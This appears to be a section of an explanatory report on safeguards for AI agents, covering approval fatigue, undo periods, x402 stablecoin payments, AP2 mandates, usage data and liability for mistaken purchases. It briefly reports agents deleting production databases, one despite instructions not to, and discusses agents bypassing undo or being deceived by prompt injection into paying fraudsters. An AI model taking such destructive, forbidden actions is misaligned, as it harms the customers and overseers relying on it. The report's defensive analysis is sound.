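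People stop reading approval requests when there are too many, as with approvals for MCP tools. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a month, including 20 that are irreversible, one of them harmful. If a person has to approve every call, only one request in 10,000 is harmful, and approving without looking is almost always correct. If only irreversible calls need approval, the harmful one is among 20, and someone can spend a few minutes on each. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article claimed that many people who program with agents already confirm everything automatically, though this is only one person's impression.

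Railway's dashboard reduces the number of requests in another way, by collecting changes and showing them together so a person can review the whole set before any takes effect. This suits planned changes better than repairs during an outage, when an agent needs to see the result of one step before choosing the next.

### Undo

An undo period lets people reverse a deletion even if nobody recognised the mistake in advance. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it would keep volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours, as it already did for those deleted in the dashboard. It also delays the deletion of their backups. Replit (2025) introduced a seven-day undo period for databases in October 2025, some months after its AI assistant deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to.

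A 48-hour period may be too short. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so the period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed the loss immediately because customers were using the database, but a company that loses an archive on a Friday may not find out until Monday. Seven days would cover the weekend, and the additional storage costs little compared with a lost database.

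Undo also fails if the agent can bypass it. If the same token can empty the trash or shorten the recovery period, an agent trying to delete a volume may do that too. The recovery period and at least one backup should therefore be out of reach of any credential on the agent's machine.

Of these remedies, undo interferes least with an agent's work, because the agent can continue without waiting for approval. PocketOS would still have been interrupted, but Crane could have restored the volume that afternoon instead of spending Saturday piecing together other people's bookings. Undo works for data that a provider can keep, but not for actions that affect someone outside the system, such as sending an email that a customer has already read or sometimes making a payment.

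## x402 and agents that pay for the services they call

An agent that needs a new paid service in the middle of a run usually has to stop while a person opens an account with the seller, enters card details and copies an API key into the harness. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a single request without an account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and Stripe followed in September 2025. Both are designed mainly for shopping and record more than x402 does about what a person agreed to.

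By September 2026, x402 had carried almost 200 million payments. Most of them seem to have been artificial or internal to one operator, and agents probably made only a small share of the rest.

### Why accounts and cards don't suit agents

*Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) lists credit cards, prepaid API keys and subscriptions as payment methods that depend on a person. A developer can set these up in advance for services they know the agent will need, but not for services the agent discovers during the run.

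Cards are also too expensive for small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents for online card payments. If a database charges 1 cent per query, the card fee is 30 times the price. Sellers therefore prefer monthly plans or blocks of credit, which make little sense for an agent that needs three queries.

When a web server can't find a page, it answers with status code 404. According to Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, engineers set aside another code, 402 or "Payment Required", for small payments in 1997, but card fees made such payments uneconomic and the code went unused.

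### One payment, step by step

To use x402, an agent needs a wallet, which is software that holds the secret key needed to spend cryptocurrency. Nearly all payments are in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar).

Suppose that an agent is writing a market report and wants a product's price history from a data service that charges 1 cent per query:

1. The harness requests the data.
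2. The server answers with code 402, the price, the currencies it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The wallet checks the price against its limits and signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent to that address. No money has moved yet.
4. The harness repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that verifies the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, the public ledger that records it.
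6. The server returns the data and a receipt.

Polygon, which runs facilitators for its own blockchain, describes this as two round trips with no signup, API key or contract. Ordinary code can handle steps 2 to 5, so the agent can pay without an extra model call.

Sellers can charge a fixed price or, according to Coinbase's documentation, have the buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for actual use. The second option would suit a model call of unknown length. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 addresses offering it on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. Together they had earned at most $1,041 this way.

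The facilitator normally pays the blockchain's fee. Ling and colleagues put the fees for 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, so one payment costs

$355,583 ÷ 136,708,672 ≈ 0.26 cents

That is about a quarter of the price of a 1-cent query and more than twice the price of a 0.1-cent query. Circle, which issues USDC, therefore offers a service that combines many signed authorisations into one transfer.

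It matters whether the server collects payment before or after it delivers the result. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers had reported on GitHub, and nine concerned payment settlement. In one, the server checked the signature and did the work but never collected the money. Projects fixed such faults by withholding the result until the payment had gone through. This protects the seller, but not a buyer who pays and then receives useless data. The buyer has a receipt, but the exchange has no refund step, and the blockchain has no equivalent of a card customer's right to dispute a charge.

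### What a wallet limit does

The simplest limit on a wallet's spending is its balance. Suppose the owner of the market report agent puts $5 in its wallet and sets the wallet software to reject any payment above 2 cents.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent makes 500 useful queries | It spends $5; separate card payments would have added about $150 in fees |
| The agent gets stuck and repeats a paid query 250 times a minute | The wallet is empty after two minutes, and the owner has lost $5 |
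| A seller asks for $3 | The wallet refuses |
| A fraudulent seller charges 1 cent per query for invented figures | The owner loses up to $5, and the report contains false figures |

The balance also works as a shared budget for any subagents that use the wallet, but it doesn't cover the model's tokens.

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Dune, a blockchain data provider, sells queries to agents through MPP. According to Dune, an agent using the protocol authorises a spending limit for a session and then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each.

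### Mandates and confirmed purchases

An x402 payment proves that the holder of a key authorised a transfer, but it doesn't show what the wallet's owner wanted. AP2 addresses this gap with mandates, which are digitally signed records of a user's instructions. Any later change to a mandate would invalidate its signature.

Loeb & Loeb's *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes two ways to use mandates. If the user is present, an intent mandate records the request, such as "find me white running shoes", and the user then signs a cart mandate for the exact shoes and price. If the user is absent, they set limits beforehand and the agent buys within them. Cloud Wars gives the example of an agent buying concert tickets, within a price limit, the moment they go on sale.

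More than 60 companies supported AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2 has an extension for cryptocurrency, so an agent could pay with a stablecoin under a mandate that records the user's permission.

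ACP lets a user buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant finds the product and prepares the order, and the user confirms it. This works well for buying a pair of shoes, but not for an agent that needs 500 database queries overnight, when the user isn't there to confirm orders.

| Protocol | Where a person consents | Evidence in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | When funding the wallet and setting its limits | The signed transfer on a public blockchain, plus any logs that the buyer and seller kept |
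| AP2, user present | When signing the cart | Signed records of the request, the cart and the payment |
| AP2, user absent | When signing the limits in advance | Signed limits to compare with the purchase |
| ACP | When confirming the order in the chat | The confirmed order and the merchant's and payment company's records, much as for any online purchase |

The x402 evidence is the easiest to find but the least informative. Anyone can look up a transfer on the blockchain, but the blockchain doesn't record what the agent requested or whether the seller delivered it.

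### How much people and agents use x402

Because x402 payments are public, analysts can measure them without relying on the companies involved. The analysts' totals cover different periods and blockchains, and each analyst screens out suspicious payments differently. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, gives the largest count.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
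|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, without identified fake trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |

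*Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million payments made on Base by the end of September. This is hard to reconcile with the other counts, because it would leave fewer than 2 million payments for the three months after Ling and colleagues stopped counting, while Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million in 30 days of that period. Chainalysis probably counts more narrowly.

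Visa writes in the report it commissioned with the analytics firm Artemis that the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but the report's own totals give an average of about 14 cents. Typical payments may well be a fraction of a cent, with a few large ones raising the average, but then Visa's figure describes a typical payment rather than the average.

### Payments that go in a circle

Fake payments cost little because the facilitator pays the blockchain fee and a payer can recover the money by paying itself. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of one another.

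Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and went, then sorted the payments on Base into three groups:

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or all the money stays in a closed circle | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked cluster of wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any cluster the researchers identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

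The largest internal cluster belongs to a service called lnpay. One funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address. That address sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

Internal payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents might also fund them all from one account and leave similar records. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their summary they describe all the fictitious and internal payments, 85% of the total, as operators paying themselves, which goes further than their method allows. Their range for genuine independent trade is more careful, though its upper bound is more than a hundred times its lower bound. The lower bound is the $187,861 that reached a seller listed in Coinbase's catalogue from outside any linked cluster, and the upper bound is the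 $20.3 million that was not provably fictitious.

Artemis also tries to detect fake trading. It classified an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Artemis keeps its method secret so that operators can't evade it, which means nobody else can check it.

Hodge estimated what share of the remaining payments came from agents. He removed self-payments, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A strict test attributed 0.6% of this to agents and a permissive one 7.5%, or between about $154,000 and $1.9 million since May 2025. The true share could be higher, because both tests rely on payments varying in size and so miss an agent that keeps buying the same 1-cent query. It can't be determined from blockchain records, where an agent and an ordinary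 script leave the same trace.

Hodge estimates agents' total spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in an hour spent more than all these agents together did in four months, even at the upper estimate.

Some of the other activity was speculation. Much of the volume in late 2025 was consistent with people using x402 to create "meme" tokens (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) in the hope that their price would rise. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly value of payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Agents probably weren't responsible for most of the November volume, so the fall doesn't show that they stopped buying.

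Few sellers earn much. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base in June 2026, but they shared only 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. About half of the servers that Ling and colleagues contacted still answered with a request for payment.

Companies continue to invest in the protocol despite these figures. The x402 Foundation, which now manages it, began operating in July 2026 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

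### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a holiday flat for up to £600, and the agent pays a fraudster who has copied a real advertisement. The user can argue that they never approved this payment, and the bank can answer that the agent had valid permission and stayed within its limit. Visa lists four parties who might be held responsible for such a purchase: the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant.

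There is a good case for holding users responsible for losses, since they chose the agent, benefit from its work, and would have little reason to set careful limits if someone else covered every loss. But users can't inspect a model or correct its faults, while payment companies can detect suspicious patterns across many customers and spread the losses. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that British payment providers already bear most losses from unauthorised transactions. The difficulty is that a user may have authorised the agent but not the particular purchase.

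Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that regulators might follow Britain's rules for bank customers who are tricked by fraudsters into making a transfer. The customer's provider must usually refund them, up to £85,000, and split the cost equally with the recipient's provider. In the example, the user would get £600 back and each provider would lose £300. Freshfields warns that agents can make payments so quickly that the total could grow large, and advises providers to agree with agent developers on how to share the risk.

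These rules concern fraud, so they wouldn't help a user whose agent booked a genuine flat in the wrong month. For such mistakes, it seems reasonable to decide who pays by the limits the user set. The user would pay for a poor choice within those limits, and whoever should have enforced them would pay for anything beyond.

Regulators have recognised the problem but have not resolved it. In March 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). The same month, the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. A government consultation from 14 July to 6 October asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised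 payments need to change. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that the government also sees uncertainty over liability as a material barrier to adopting AI in finance.

New rules for banks might not apply to x402. The consultation proposed regulating payments in stablecoins issued in Britain, but 99.6% of the value transferred through x402 is in USDC, which an American company issues.

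### Whether a signed mandate shows informed consent

Supporters of mandates argue that a signature proves what the user agreed to. Cloud Wars describes AP2's sequence of signed records as an audit trail that nobody can repudiate. If a merchant sends size 43 shoes but the signed cart lists size 41, the mandate is enough to resolve the dispute immediately.

But a signature shows only that someone used the key, not that they read or understood the cart. The problem is worse when the user is absent. Suppose a user signs a mandate for two concert tickets under $400, and the agent buys two seats behind a pillar for $390. The purchase satisfies every signed condition, yet the user would have refused it.

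A cart mandate is good evidence that the user accepted a particular purchase, whereas limits signed in advance show only what the agent was allowed to do. The saved prompts for Claude Code's scheduled tasks have the same limitation. More detailed mandates would help, but if a user has to specify the row, the view and the seller's refund policy, having an agent buy the tickets may save little effort.

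### Whether wallet limits are enough when an agent is deceived

The case for relying on limits is strongest for small payments. If a person needs ten seconds to approve a payment and values their time at $30 an hour, the approval costs about 8 cents, which is more than the average payment of 5.5 cents that Jin and colleagues measured. A limit avoids this cost and caps the loss whatever the cause, including prompt injection.

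However, a spending limit doesn't control whom an agent pays. A fraudster who gets $5 from each of 10,000 agents makes $50,000, and hardly any of the owners will investigate. Payment companies may miss the fraud too because, as Hodge points out, agents' payments are too small for controls based on value and too numerous for controls based on the number of transactions. The invented figures in the market report could also cost the agent's owner far more than $5 if they lead to a bad decision.

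Spending limits fail if an attacker can bypass the software that enforces them. Missing security controls were the most common problem in Jin and colleagues' sample, accounting for 118 of the 377 reports. In one report, a server wrote API credentials into its logs. If a wallet's key leaked this way, an attacker could ignore the 2-cent limit per query and take the whole balance. Some projects therefore keep the key in a separate program, which signs payments for the agent without revealing the key to it.

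Small balances and separate keys are probably enough for buying cheap data, as long as someone checks the data before relying on it. Larger purchases also need a list of approved sellers or a person's confirmation. Such a list would also block honest sellers that the agent discovers during a run.
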